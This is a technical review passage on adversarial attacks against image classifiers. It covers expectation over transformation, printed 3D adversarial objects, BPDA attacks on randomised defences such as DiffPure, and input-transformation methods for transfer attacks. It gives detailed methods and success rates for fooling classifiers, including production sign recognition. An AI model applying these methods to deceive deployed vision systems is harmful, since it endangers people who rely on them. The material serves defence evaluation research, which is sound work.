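A linear model with weights $w=(3,-1,2,-2)$ scores an image of four pixels in a row. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, and the attacker wants to raise it. The image reaches the model unchanged half the time, and otherwise every pixel moves one place to the right, with the last one wrapping round to the front.

The plain sign attack is computed without the shift and gives the perturbation $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$. On the unshifted image, this raises the score by $(3+1+2+2)\epsilon=8\epsilon$. The shift turns the perturbation into $\epsilon(-1,1,-1,1)$, which has the wrong sign everywhere and lowers the score by $8\epsilon$.

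EOT also uses the gradient for the shifted image. After the shift, the second weight multiplies the first pixel, the third weight multiplies the second pixel, and so on, so this gradient is $(-1,2,-2,3)$. Its average with $w$ is $(1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$, and the sign step is $\epsilon(1,1,0,1)$. The table adds two variants that also change the third pixel.

| Perturbation | Unshifted | Shifted | Mean |
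|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$, plain sign attack | $8\epsilon$ | $-8\epsilon$ | $0$ |
| $\epsilon(1,1,0,1)$, averaged gradient | $0$ | $4\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon(1,1,-1,1)$ | $-2\epsilon$ | $6\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |

Averaging raises the mean gain from 0 to $2\epsilon$, the most that any perturbation within the limit can achieve, but lowers the best-case gain from $8\epsilon$ to $4\epsilon$. The attacker would need a limit four times as large to raise the mean to $8\epsilon$, the plain attack's gain on an unshifted image.

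The attacker has to average the two gradients before taking the sign. They have opposite signs at every pixel, so averaging the signs instead would give zero everywhere.

The example also shows a weakness of the objective. Changing the third pixel doesn't affect the mean, but it can affect how many positions the attack succeeds in. If the model errs when its score rises by more than $\epsilon$, then $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$ fools it in both positions, while $\epsilon(1,1,0,1)$ fools it in only one.

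Attacks on real networks average log-probabilities over transformed views of the example, so some views affect the gradient more than others. In a targeted attack, views that already succeed have almost no gradient left, so the gradient comes mostly from the views that fail. In an untargeted attack that maximises cross-entropy, the gradient is smallest where the model is still confidently correct, so the hardest views may contribute little.

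### Transformed images, rendered objects and prints

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT in three settings, always with randomly chosen target labels and on Inception-v3, the classifier they had used to build the examples. For flat images, they built one example from each of the first 1,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. They then classified every example under 1,000 new random combinations of rotation, rescaling, translation, brightness change and noise.

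For three-dimensional objects, the attacker controls only the texture (the colour pattern on the surface), and the transformation is rendering the object as an image. For a fixed pose and camera distance, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so rendering also has the form $Ax+b$, with a new $A$ and $b$ for each pose. Each step averaged over 40 views and, because rendering takes time, could reuse up to 80% of them from the step before. Ten objects with 20 target labels each gave 200 examples, and each example was tested on 100 random views.

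Finally, they printed two of these objects in colour, a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them.

| Test | Target label (%) | Another wrong label (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, mean | 96.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 200 rendered objects, mean | 83.4 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Printed turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
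| Printed baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The targeted success rates are the informative ones because the random transformations alone made the classifier wrong on about 30% of the views of the clean images. An untargeted success rate would have included these errors, which the perturbation did not cause. Clean images received the target label in only 0.01% of views. Unperturbed prints of the turtle and the baseball were classified correctly every time.

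Success varied much more among the rendered objects than among the images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points against 4.4, and a minority of the objects did far worse than the mean. Many of the failures still produced labels related to the target. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, the next most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

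The prints go well beyond the flat sheets that Kurakin and colleagues photographed, but there are only two, and the photographs aren't a random sample of viewpoints. The prints were also tested on the same classifier used to design them, so the results don't show whether the turtle would fool any other classifier.

### Choosing the distribution

The attacker chooses $\mathcal D$ by guessing how the image will change before it reaches the classifier. Morgulis and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects how well an example survives in the real world, and their printed signs fooled the sign recognition of a production car in drive-by tests. Athalye and colleagues widened the ranges as they moved from digital files to physical objects. The brightness and noise values in the table use a scale from 0 to 1.

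| Change | Flat images | Rendered objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way | any | any |
| Size | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Position | anywhere in the frame | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Added brightness | ±0.05 | – | ±0.15 |
| Multiplied brightness | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel | – | – | ±0.15, and a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 |
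| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The separate changes to each colour channel simulate the printer's colours varying from one print to the next. Athalye and colleagues included a crude range of these errors in the distribution and optimised for a texture that tolerated them, rather than measuring the errors and correcting for them. They expect that a better printer, or a more precise model of this one, would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

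EOT does not guarantee that an example will survive transformations outside the chosen distribution $\mathcal D$. In the four-pixel example, suppose the image moves by two places, a shift that $\mathcal D$ did not include. The averaged perturbation $\epsilon(1,1,0,1)$ then lowers the score by $\epsilon$, while the plain sign attack raises it by $8\epsilon$. Networks trained on photographs are less erratic, since they tend to respond similarly to nearby views. The printed turtle, for instance, was still classified as a "rifle" in three photographs under very different lighting, although the lighting model used to design it was rough. Three photographs are only an illustration, so someone who needs an example to hold under a particular condition should include that condition in $\mathcal D$.

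According to Athalye and colleagues, a wider distribution of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. An adversarial example needs a smaller perturbation to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, translation and rescaling together. The four-pixel example suggests that this is because different transformations require different changes to the same pixel, so much of the perturbation cancels out.

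Their measurements are consistent with this. The average distance per pixel in LAB space was $5.6\times10^{-5}$ for the flat images and $5.9\times10^{-3}$ for the rendered objects, about a hundred times as large. The comparison is imperfect because the objects and the penalty weights also differed. No perturbation budget is enough if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, since nothing of the perturbation remains.

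Athalye and colleagues compared their examples with clean images, so their results don't show how much EOT adds to an ordinary attack of the same size. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, compared attacks with and without EOT, using PGD and an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested models classified correctly, and the transformations in their EOT distribution were five operations that defenders use to clean up images. The table gives the percentage of examples that still fooled the model after each operation.

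| Operation | ResNet-50, plain PGD | ResNet-50, with EOT | ViT-B, plain PGD | ViT-B, with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 61.4 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Non-local means | 26.9 | 81.3 | 35.9 | 86.4 |
| Total variation minimisation | 26.3 | 89.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| JPEG compression | 27.9 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Cropping and rescaling | 86.8 | 79.4 | 96.4 | 95.6 |

(A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Non-local means averages similar patches of the image. Total variation minimisation flattens small differences between neighbouring pixels.)

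On ResNet-50, EOT adds between 34 and 63 points for the first four operations without increasing the budget. On the vision transformer ViT-B, there is little room for improvement except against two of the denoisers.

Including a transformation in $\mathcal D$ does not guarantee that examples will survive it better. Aldahdooh and colleagues also included cropping and rescaling, yet the success rate under it fell slightly on nine of the ten models they tested. They attribute the drop to the way cropping moves pixels to new positions. It may also reflect the trade-off in the four-pixel example. Plain examples already survived a crop of two pixels at each edge fairly well, and optimisation may have traded some of that success for larger gains under other transformations.

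### Testing defences that randomise their input

Some defences randomly transform the input. An ordinary attack computes its gradient for one random draw, and the defence then classifies the image under another, so the attack fails and the defence looks strong. EOT applies directly to these defences. It is easier to apply here than in the physical world because the defence's code specifies the exact distribution of transformations, while an attacker using a printed image has to guess how a camera will distort it.

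In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used EOT this way against several 2018 conference defences that relied on gradient masking. Their attacker knows the model and the distribution of the randomness, but not the values the defence will draw at test time.

One defence enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, and Inception-v3 still had an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT, which draws new combinations at each step, reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and reached the chosen target label every time. An example counted as successful only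 if it fooled the classifier in all ten random draws. The designers' attack had overfitted its fixed set of combinations, much as an ordinary attack overfits a single view.

A second defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units inside the network instead of changing the image. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten of ten draws. These results aren't due to EOT alone, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also had to fix a division by very small numbers that made the gradients explode.

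Some defences combine randomness with an operation that has no useful derivative. One deletes random pixels and fills them in by total variation minimisation, and another rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. The attack runs the real operation on the forward pass but treats it as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Combined with EOT, it reached a 100% targeted success rate and reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defences from over 60% to 0%, at the smallest perturbation budget the designers had considered.

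### The objection from diffusion-based defences

DiffPure, one of the defences in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, uses far more randomness than a change of size or position. It adds noise to the incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. The removal usually adds new noise as well. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that EOT is inadequate for testing such a defence because the attacker optimises the average over many random draws, while the test uses one new draw, which is in effect a different system. They conclude that EOT is a kind of transfer attack in which the surrogate and the victim are different random versions of the same defence.

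They measured how much this matters on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 PGD steps. Fixing the random seeds also let them give the attacker the same random draw that the test would use.

| Attack | Accuracy of the defended classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0 |
| PGD built on one fixed draw, tested on another | 77.4 |
| PGD with uncontrolled randomness | 71.9 |
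| PGD with EOT, 15 draws per step | 59.3 |
| PGD built and tested on the same fixed draw | 23.7 |

Accuracy is 48 points lower when the attacker knows the draw than under ordinary PGD, while EOT lowers it by only about 13 points. The pattern was similar on 200 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255 and approximate gradients from BPDA. Accuracy was 63.7% without EOT, 59.0% with it, and 29.5% with the draw fixed.

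The directions of the perturbations fit this account. Perturbations built for two different draws had an average correlation of 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with the one built for a given draw. In Liu and Wei's tests, accuracy fell further when an attack was closer to the direction built for the test draw. They infer that most of the robustness previously reported for diffusion-based defences comes from gradient masking by randomness, which EOT does not remove.

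The measurements are convincing, but the conclusion depends on what the attacker can know. If the defender draws new noise after the image arrives, the attacker cannot optimise against that draw. The best an attacker can do is find a perturbation that succeeds for as many draws as possible, which is what EOT attempts. In that case, the 23.7% describes an attacker with information that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explicitly denied their own attacker. It would be the relevant figure for a defence with a fixed or predictable seed. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly falls between these two cases, because one favourable draw is enough.

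A low correlation also does not by itself prove that EOT is a poor attack. In the four-pixel example, $\epsilon(1,1,0,1)$ has a correlation (cosine) of −0.29 with the best perturbation for the unshifted image and +0.29 with the best for the shifted image. Yet no other perturbation has a higher mean gain.

In general, if the best directions for two random draws have an average correlation of $\rho$, no single direction can have an average correlation above $\sqrt\rho$ with all of them. For the 0.08 that Liu and Wei measured, this limit is about 0.29. An attacker who doesn't know the draw therefore can't close most of the gap between 0.17 and 1.

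A stronger attack may be able to narrow the gap between 0.17 and 0.29. Liu and Wei expect that an attack closer to the fixed-draw direction, possibly EOT with many more samples, would lower the accuracy further. Their compute limited them to 15 draws per step, and they ran EOT only once, though they ran their other attacks three times. They also cite two other evaluations that put DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 46% under stronger attacks, compared with the 70.64% its designers reported. The diffusion models may not have been identical, but the figures suggest that 59.3% overstates the accuracy the defence would keep against a well-funded attacker who lacks the seed.

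How much the objection matters also depends on how strongly the randomness changes the result. The objection applies in principle to the defence that resizes and pads the image, since the attacker doesn't know the test draw there either. In practice, a single perturbation fooled that defence in all ten draws, so it transferred almost perfectly between draws. In DiffPure, by contrast, Liu and Wei found that the purified images varied about 170 times as much with the random noise as with small changes to the input image.

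If a defence averages over its own random draws before answering, as randomised smoothing does, most of the mismatch disappears because the test uses nearly the same average that EOT optimises. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applied smoothing to a readout of a model's confidence in its answers about images. This protected the readout against perturbations transferred from an attack that did not account for the smoothing. An EOT attack on the smoothed readout shifted the confidence up to nineteen times as far. It reduced the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, to between 0.10 and 0.20. Chance is 0.5, so the readout was generally more confident about wrong answers than right ones.

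The objection matters little for printed objects. Each photograph involves a new random transformation that the attacker could not know in advance, and the 82% for the turtle was measured on such photographs. That figure already includes any loss from optimising for the average transformation when each photograph shows only one view.

The objection does matter when someone takes high accuracy under EOT as proof that a defence is sound. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised CIFAR-10 defence with PGD averaged over five draws, and with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the defence was less accurate on examples transferred from a ResNet-50 than it was under AutoAttack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list such a result among the signs of obfuscated gradients, because an attacker with full access to the defence should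 do at least as well as one without it. The averaged attack may have been too weak to find the errors that the transferred examples exposed.

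## Transforming the input so that an example works on other models

EOT optimises a perturbation to survive changes that the attacker expects the image to undergo. Much the same procedure helps an example transfer to unseen models, including models that never transform their input. The attacker randomly transforms the image during optimisation so that the surrogate computes its answer a little differently, as another model might. This technique, called input diversity, is the basis of the strongest untargeted attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, although its most common form can weaken an attack built on a robust surrogate.

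### Why a transformed input can stand in for another model

A surrogate $f$ preceded by a transformation $\tau$ is also a classifier, since it takes an image and returns label probabilities. In the four-pixel example, the model with weights $(3,-1,2,-2)$ gives the shifted image the same score that a model with weights $(-1,2,-2,3)$ would give the unshifted one. An attacker who has only the first model but averages over both positions is therefore attacking two linear models.

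A deep surrogate network applied to transformed inputs is a useful stand-in for another model only if it still recognises the transformed object. It usually does when the transformation is a small shift. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, 2025) describes neural networks as spatially invariant, meaning that an object's position does not affect its label. The transformed surrogate is then about as accurate as the original, but its gradient differs at individual pixels. Averaging the gradients from several shifts keeps what they have in common and cancels much of what depends on the exact pixel grid.

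*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more formal. It defines the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses on natural images. A good surrogate and a good victim both have a low average loss, so they are close together. The surrogate combined with a mild transformation is also close to them, and attacking many such combinations should make the example more likely to fool the victim.

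This distance is a weak basis for the conclusion because it compares only averages. Two classifiers that err on entirely different images can have a distance of zero, and their gradients may differ. Guo and colleagues' analogy with training is more persuasive. Just as extra versions of the training images keep a model from overfitting its data, extra versions of the surrogate should keep a perturbation from overfitting one model. The analogy also suggests that a perturbation can still overfit to quirks of the surrogate that survive every transformation, because all the versions share one set of weights.

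Unlike in EOT, the victim of a transfer attack receives $x+\delta$ unchanged. The attacker uses the transformations only to compute the gradient, so they need not be realistic, and some attacks shuffle pieces of the image. In EOT, the victim's surroundings indicate which transformations to choose. Transfer attacks lack this guide, so researchers choose transformations by trying them on other models.

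The same transformation can make an adversarial example robust or help it transfer to other models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged over random resizing and padding because the defence they were attacking resized and padded the image. The DIM attack uses resizing and padding against models that do neither.

### From resizing to combined operations

The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) was the first attack of this kind. At each step, with probability $p$, it shrinks the image by a random amount and pads it at random back to full size. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. With a smallest allowed size of 0.9 times the original, a 224-pixel image may shrink to about 202 pixels a side, which leaves up to 22 pixels of border to divide between opposite edges. The attacker computes one gradient per step on the result:

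$$g_t=\nabla_\delta L\big(f(\tau_t(x+\delta_t)),y\big).$$

A ten-step attack therefore needs ten gradient evaluations, the same as I-FGSM. Each step uses the gradient from only one random draw, but attackers usually add momentum, which averages the gradients across steps.

The Scale Invariant Method (SIM) changes the image's brightness instead of its geometry. It makes several copies of the image, multiplies all pixel values in each copy by a different factor, and averages the gradients computed on the copies. With $m$ copies, each step requires computing $m$ gradients.

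Admix adds a faint random image from another category to the input, so the surrogate receives roughly $x+\delta+\eta x'$, where $x'$ is the added image and $\eta$ is small. The attacker still computes the loss for the original label $y$. Because the added image keeps changing, the perturbation has to work alongside features of many different objects, which presumably makes it harder to rely on accidental details of one image.

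Later attacks change parts of the image separately. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) splits the image into blocks and applies a different random transformation to each. Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) rearranges the blocks and rotates them. Even a two-by-two grid has 24 possible orders, so these attacks generate far more varied copies than a single shift of the whole image can. BSR is based on the idea that different models attend to different regions of an image, and that shuffling makes the perturbation depend less on where the surrogate attends.

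Learn to Transform (L2T) learns during the attack which combination of transformations to apply to each image at each step.

OPS, the attack that Guo and colleagues propose, combines random operations with random noise. Its basic operations include common image augmentations, the scaling from SIM and the resizing from DIM. It strings them into chains of one to four operations, with equally many chains of each length. It also draws $N_e$ noise patterns $\xi_j$, whose largest values range from half the budget to three times the budget, and applies $N_p$ random chains $\tau_{ij}$ to each noisy image. The gradient is the average over all these copies and the unaltered one:

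$$g_t=\frac{1}{N_pN_e+1}\Big[\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta_t),y\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_p}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(\tau_{ij}(x+\delta_t+\xi_j)),y\big)\Big].$$

The noise affects only this calculation, and the final perturbation stays within the budget. With the default $N_p=N_e=5$, each step needs 26 gradients, so a ten-step attack needs 260. With $N_p=N_e=30$, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues tried, a ten-step attack needs 9,010.

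### What the transformations gain and what they cost

Wang and colleagues ran all of these attacks with momentum on the same ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives average success rates as percentages, and the overall figure again includes the surrogate.

| Attack | Overall average | Unseen ordinary models | Defences | Gradient evaluations in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone (MI-FGSM) | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 10 |
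| SIM | 47.9 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 10 × number of copies |
| DIM | 49.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 | 10 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 | not stated |
| SIA | 71.1 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 10 × number of copies |
| BSR | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 | 10 × number of copies |
| L2T | 76.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 | not stated |
| OPS | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 260 at its default setting |

DIM gains 16.6 points on unseen ordinary models with the least extra computation of any attack in the table, because it adds no gradient evaluations. The later attacks gain more because they use more varied transformations and also average over more copies. The benchmark results do not include how many copies each attack used, though Wang and colleagues urge others to report how much computation their attacks need.

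Comparing DIM with DEM suggests that the number of copies accounts for a good part of the progress. DIM resizes one image, and DEM averages the gradient over several images resized by different factors. That change alone raises the overall average from 49.6% to 68.1%, above Admix and several newer attacks with more elaborate transformations.

The OPS figure needs particularly careful interpretation. Guo and colleagues tested OPS with a smaller surrogate, ResNet-18, and reported these success rates on the vision transformer ViT.

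| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | not stated | 51.6 |
| OPS, $N_p=N_e=5$ | 260 | 58.7 |
| OPS, $N_p=N_e=10$ | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| OPS, $N_p=N_e=30$ | 9,010 | 76.3 |

In the OPS paper, OPS beats L2T on ViT by 7 points at its default setting and by 25 at its largest. In the benchmark, it leads by 27 points (90.6% against 63.2%). Against randomised smoothing, its lead is 9 and 24 points in the OPS paper and 30 in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues do not state which OPS setting they ran, but the benchmark gaps look closer to those at the largest setting. The 91.2% may therefore come from an attack that used hundreds of times as many gradients as DIM.

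More copies bring diminishing returns. Going from 260 gradients to 1,010 adds 12.5 points on ViT, and a further ninefold increase adds only 5.1. Guo and colleagues found that success levels off at around 20 for both numbers. They also found that when OPS uses few samples, DIM and DEM do better at a similar running time, because OPS then often draws none of the resizing operations, which are among the most effective. L2T also used so much memory that Guo and colleagues attacked two images at a time with it instead of 32.

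The adversarially trained model remains difficult. DIM, SIM and Admix add about one point at most to the 40.6% that momentum alone scores on it. L2T reaches 48.6% and OPS 60.9%. Resizing and brightness changes evidently give an ordinary surrogate little resemblance to a robust model. (TIM, which smooths the gradient instead of averaging over copies, has a different pattern of strengths on defended models.)

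### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack can succeed even if the surrogate and victim models misclassify the image differently, but a targeted perturbation must contain features that both models classify as the chosen object.

Wang and colleagues tested several input transformations in targeted attacks built on the same surrogate. L2T had the highest average at 56.6%, followed by Everywhere, which was designed for targeted attacks, at 41.3%. Everywhere spreads the target's features over many small regions so that they overlap with whatever region the victim attends to. ODI, another targeted method, averaged 21.9%. Using an idea taken directly from the physical-world experiments, it pastes the image onto random three-dimensional objects and renders them under random viewpoints and lighting, although the victim receives only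 the flat image.

The last column of the table gives the success rate of I-FGSM, a weak untargeted attack, counting any wrong label as a success. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | L2T, targeted | BSR, targeted | OPS, targeted | I-FGSM, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.5 | 27.2 | 19.7 | 36.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 79.4 | 15.1 | 27.3 | 17.7 |
| ViT | 41.5 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
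| Swin | 84.3 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 15.7 |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.2 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| HGD | 86.8 | 17.7 | 70.0 | 5.9 |
| RS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 26.2 |
| NRP | 2.7 | 0.1 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| DiffPure | 2.9 | 0.1 | 39.1 | 8.7 |

L2T transfers very well to ordinary models, but it almost never makes the adversarially trained model output the chosen label. HGD is the only defence it regularly defeats. Its untargeted success rate on the adversarially trained model is much higher, at 48.6%, which fits the suspicion that most of those successes are the model's ordinary errors.

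OPS shows the reverse pattern, with 19.7% on VGG-16 and 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, where no other attack in this comparison exceeds 0.2%. Taken at face value, these results mean that OPS finds target features that defended models recognise and ordinary models mostly do not.

A scoring error is at least as plausible. On the adversarially trained model, RS and NRP, the OPS figures are only 5 to 10 points above those of I-FGSM when any wrong label counts. The figures would look about like this if the evaluation of OPS on the defences had counted every error instead of only the target label. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, which doesn't fit their statement that all the targeted attacks have limited effect on defences. The image experiments in the main text of the OPS paper are all untargeted, so they can't show which explanation is right. Recounting the target labels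 on the saved images would show whether there was a scoring error. Until someone does so, these figures support no conclusion about OPS against defences.

### Resizing and padding with a robust surrogate

All the results so far come from ordinary surrogates. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested whether DIM's resizing and padding also help when the surrogate is adversarially trained. They ran a ten-step momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated it five times with new random draws. The ordinary and robust surrogates were both ResNet-50 networks, and neither was used as a victim. The table compares success rates in per cent without the transformation ($p=0$) and with it at every step ($p=1$).

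| Victim | Ordinary surrogate, without | Ordinary surrogate, with | Robust surrogate, without | Robust surrogate, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

The transformation adds 14.6 points for the ordinary surrogate and subtracts 10.3 for the robust one. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the ordinary surrogate's curve climbs and the robust surrogate's falls. The robust surrogate is still better with the transformation on. The loss matters mainly when evaluating a defence, because a tester who leaves the transformation on with a robust surrogate will report a weaker attack than that surrogate could have produced.

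Jiang and Chen tested how much robustness a surrogate needs by comparing ResNet-50s that differ only in the perturbation budget of their adversarial training. The victim model was Swin-B, and the test used 500 images.

| Training budget | Without (%) | With (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
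| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Even the smallest amount of adversarial training reverses the effect on Swin-B. On ViT-B the turning point is less certain, and the harm is clear only at training budgets of 2/255 and above. The table also shows that slight adversarial training of the surrogate raises success from 41.2% to 88.4% without any transformation, while resizing and padding raise it only to 54.2% on the ordinary surrogate.

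The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Jiang and Chen added resizing and padding to ten published attacks, using a different software library with other default settings. With the robust surrogate and Swin-B as the victim, success fell for all ten attacks, including SIA (from 46.1% to 40.4%) and BSR (from 41.2% to 36.1%). With the ordinary surrogate, nine of the ten improved. But the plain momentum attack on the robust surrogate lost only 1.7 points, compared with 13.1 in the main experiment. On images that both models classify correctly when clean, the pooled effect was −3.9 points with the robust surrogate and +0.8 with the ordinary one. The ten attacks share many components and the same images, so they are equivalent to about five independent tests.

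The effect is weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, with the transformation applied half the time, four ordinary surrogates gained 2.1 to 3.9 points and two robust ones lost 3.6 and 4.3. On CIFAR-100 the effect nearly vanished, ranging from −0.1 to +1.5 points. This may be because all the CIFAR-100 victims were robust models, rather than because of image size. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a robust surrogate lost 6.8 points against an ordinary victim and nothing against a robust one.

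### How much of the harm comes from resizing

Resizing an image interpolates between pixels, which blurs fine detail, while shifting it within the frame leaves that detail intact. Jiang and Chen tested the two operations separately and together. Across twelve pairs of a robust surrogate and a victim model, the attack's success rate was 73.5% with neither operation, 71.4% with shifting alone, 64.0% with resizing alone and 61.5% with both.

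Resizing thus accounts for a loss of 9.7 points and shifting for 2.3, so resizing makes up 81% of the combined loss of 12.0 points. The complete DIM operation differs slightly from the sum of these two parts and causes a loss of 14.2 points, of which resizing makes up 68%. This experiment enlarged the images before padding, because a shrunken image cannot fill the frame without some shift. The usual version, which shrinks the images, caused a loss of 9.1 points on the same pairs, so these shares may not apply to it exactly.

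Both operations helped with ordinary surrogates, and the shift helped more. Using an interpolation method that blurs less cut the harm on robust surrogates by about half, which supports the view that blurring causes the harm.

### Gradient alignment, bias and variance

If resizing steers the perturbation away from what fools the victim, it should also make the surrogate's gradient less like the victim's. Jiang and Chen computed the surrogate's gradient at the clean image with and without the transformation, averaging over 20 random draws for the transformed version, and compared its signs with those of the victim's gradient. They measured agreement by the cosine between the two sign patterns, which is 1 if every sign agrees and 0 if half of them do.

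The transformation raised this cosine by 0.0053 on average for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 0.0004 for the robust ones. In a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 signs, that is about 400 more matching signs for the ordinary surrogate and 30 fewer for the robust ones. The increase was clear for all three pairs with the ordinary surrogate. Eight of the nine robust pairs showed a decrease, but only two of the nine changes were clearly distinguishable from zero. A shift of 30 signs can't by itself explain a loss of ten points, and Jiang and Chen don't claim that it does. Alignment at the clean image also did not predict which images the transformation would help or harm. Measurements along all ten steps of the attack did somewhat better, but the best explained only about 12% of the variation.

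Their main explanation concerns noise. Suppose the surrogate's gradient consists of a signal $\mu$, which also raises the victim's loss, and noise that changes erratically when the input changes slightly. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, measured by squared length. The transformation multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by some factor $k$, which is small if the attacker averages over many copies. It also turns the signal away from its original direction, and $c$ is the cosine of that turn. The alignment between the attack direction and $\mu$ is then

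$$\text{without: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/\rho}},\qquad \text{with: }\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/\rho}}.$$

If $k<c^2<1$, the transformation helps exactly when

$$\rho<\frac{c^2-k}{1-c^2}.$$

If $c=0.95$ and $k=0.05$, for example, the threshold is about 8.7. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a measured $\rho$ of 1.0, so its alignment would rise from 0.71 to 0.93. The robust ResNet-50 had a $\rho$ of 37.3, so its alignment would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. Averaging improves the ordinary model's noisy gradient far more than the turn harms it, but can barely improve the robust model's clean gradient. The transformation reduces variance but adds bias.

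Measurements on fifteen surrogates partly support this account. With 20 draws, the transformed gradient varied less than a single clean gradient on all six ordinary surrogates, with variance ratios of 0.04 to 0.52. It varied more on eight of the nine robust surrogates, with ratios of 1.4 to 134, because the random resizing added more variation than it removed. The gradient was displaced by a similar amount in both groups, on average 0.98 of its length for ordinary surrogates and 0.85 for robust ones.

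The formula does not predict well. It treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, which is not accurate for real gradients. A threshold calculated from a closely related version gave the right direction for only two of seven new surrogates. The measurements also used 20 draws, whereas the attack uses one per step. The ninth robust surrogate, the ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8/255, had noisy gradients like those of an ordinary model and a variance ratio of 0.03, yet resizing and padding still lowered its result by 6.6 points. Less noise to remove is plausibly part of the explanation, but there must be another cause.

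### A rule for switching the transformation off

Jiang and Chen propose a test of the surrogate that requires no access to the victim. It measures how much the gradient turns when the input changes by at most one brightness level:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f(x+\xi_k),y)\big).$$

LGC stands for local gradient consistency. Each entry of $\xi_k$ is random between $-1/255$ and $1/255$, and $K$ is 5. The attacker averages the result over a small batch of images. If the average exceeds 0.92, the attacker skips resizing and padding, and otherwise applies them with probability 0.8. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.64 and the robust one 0.98.

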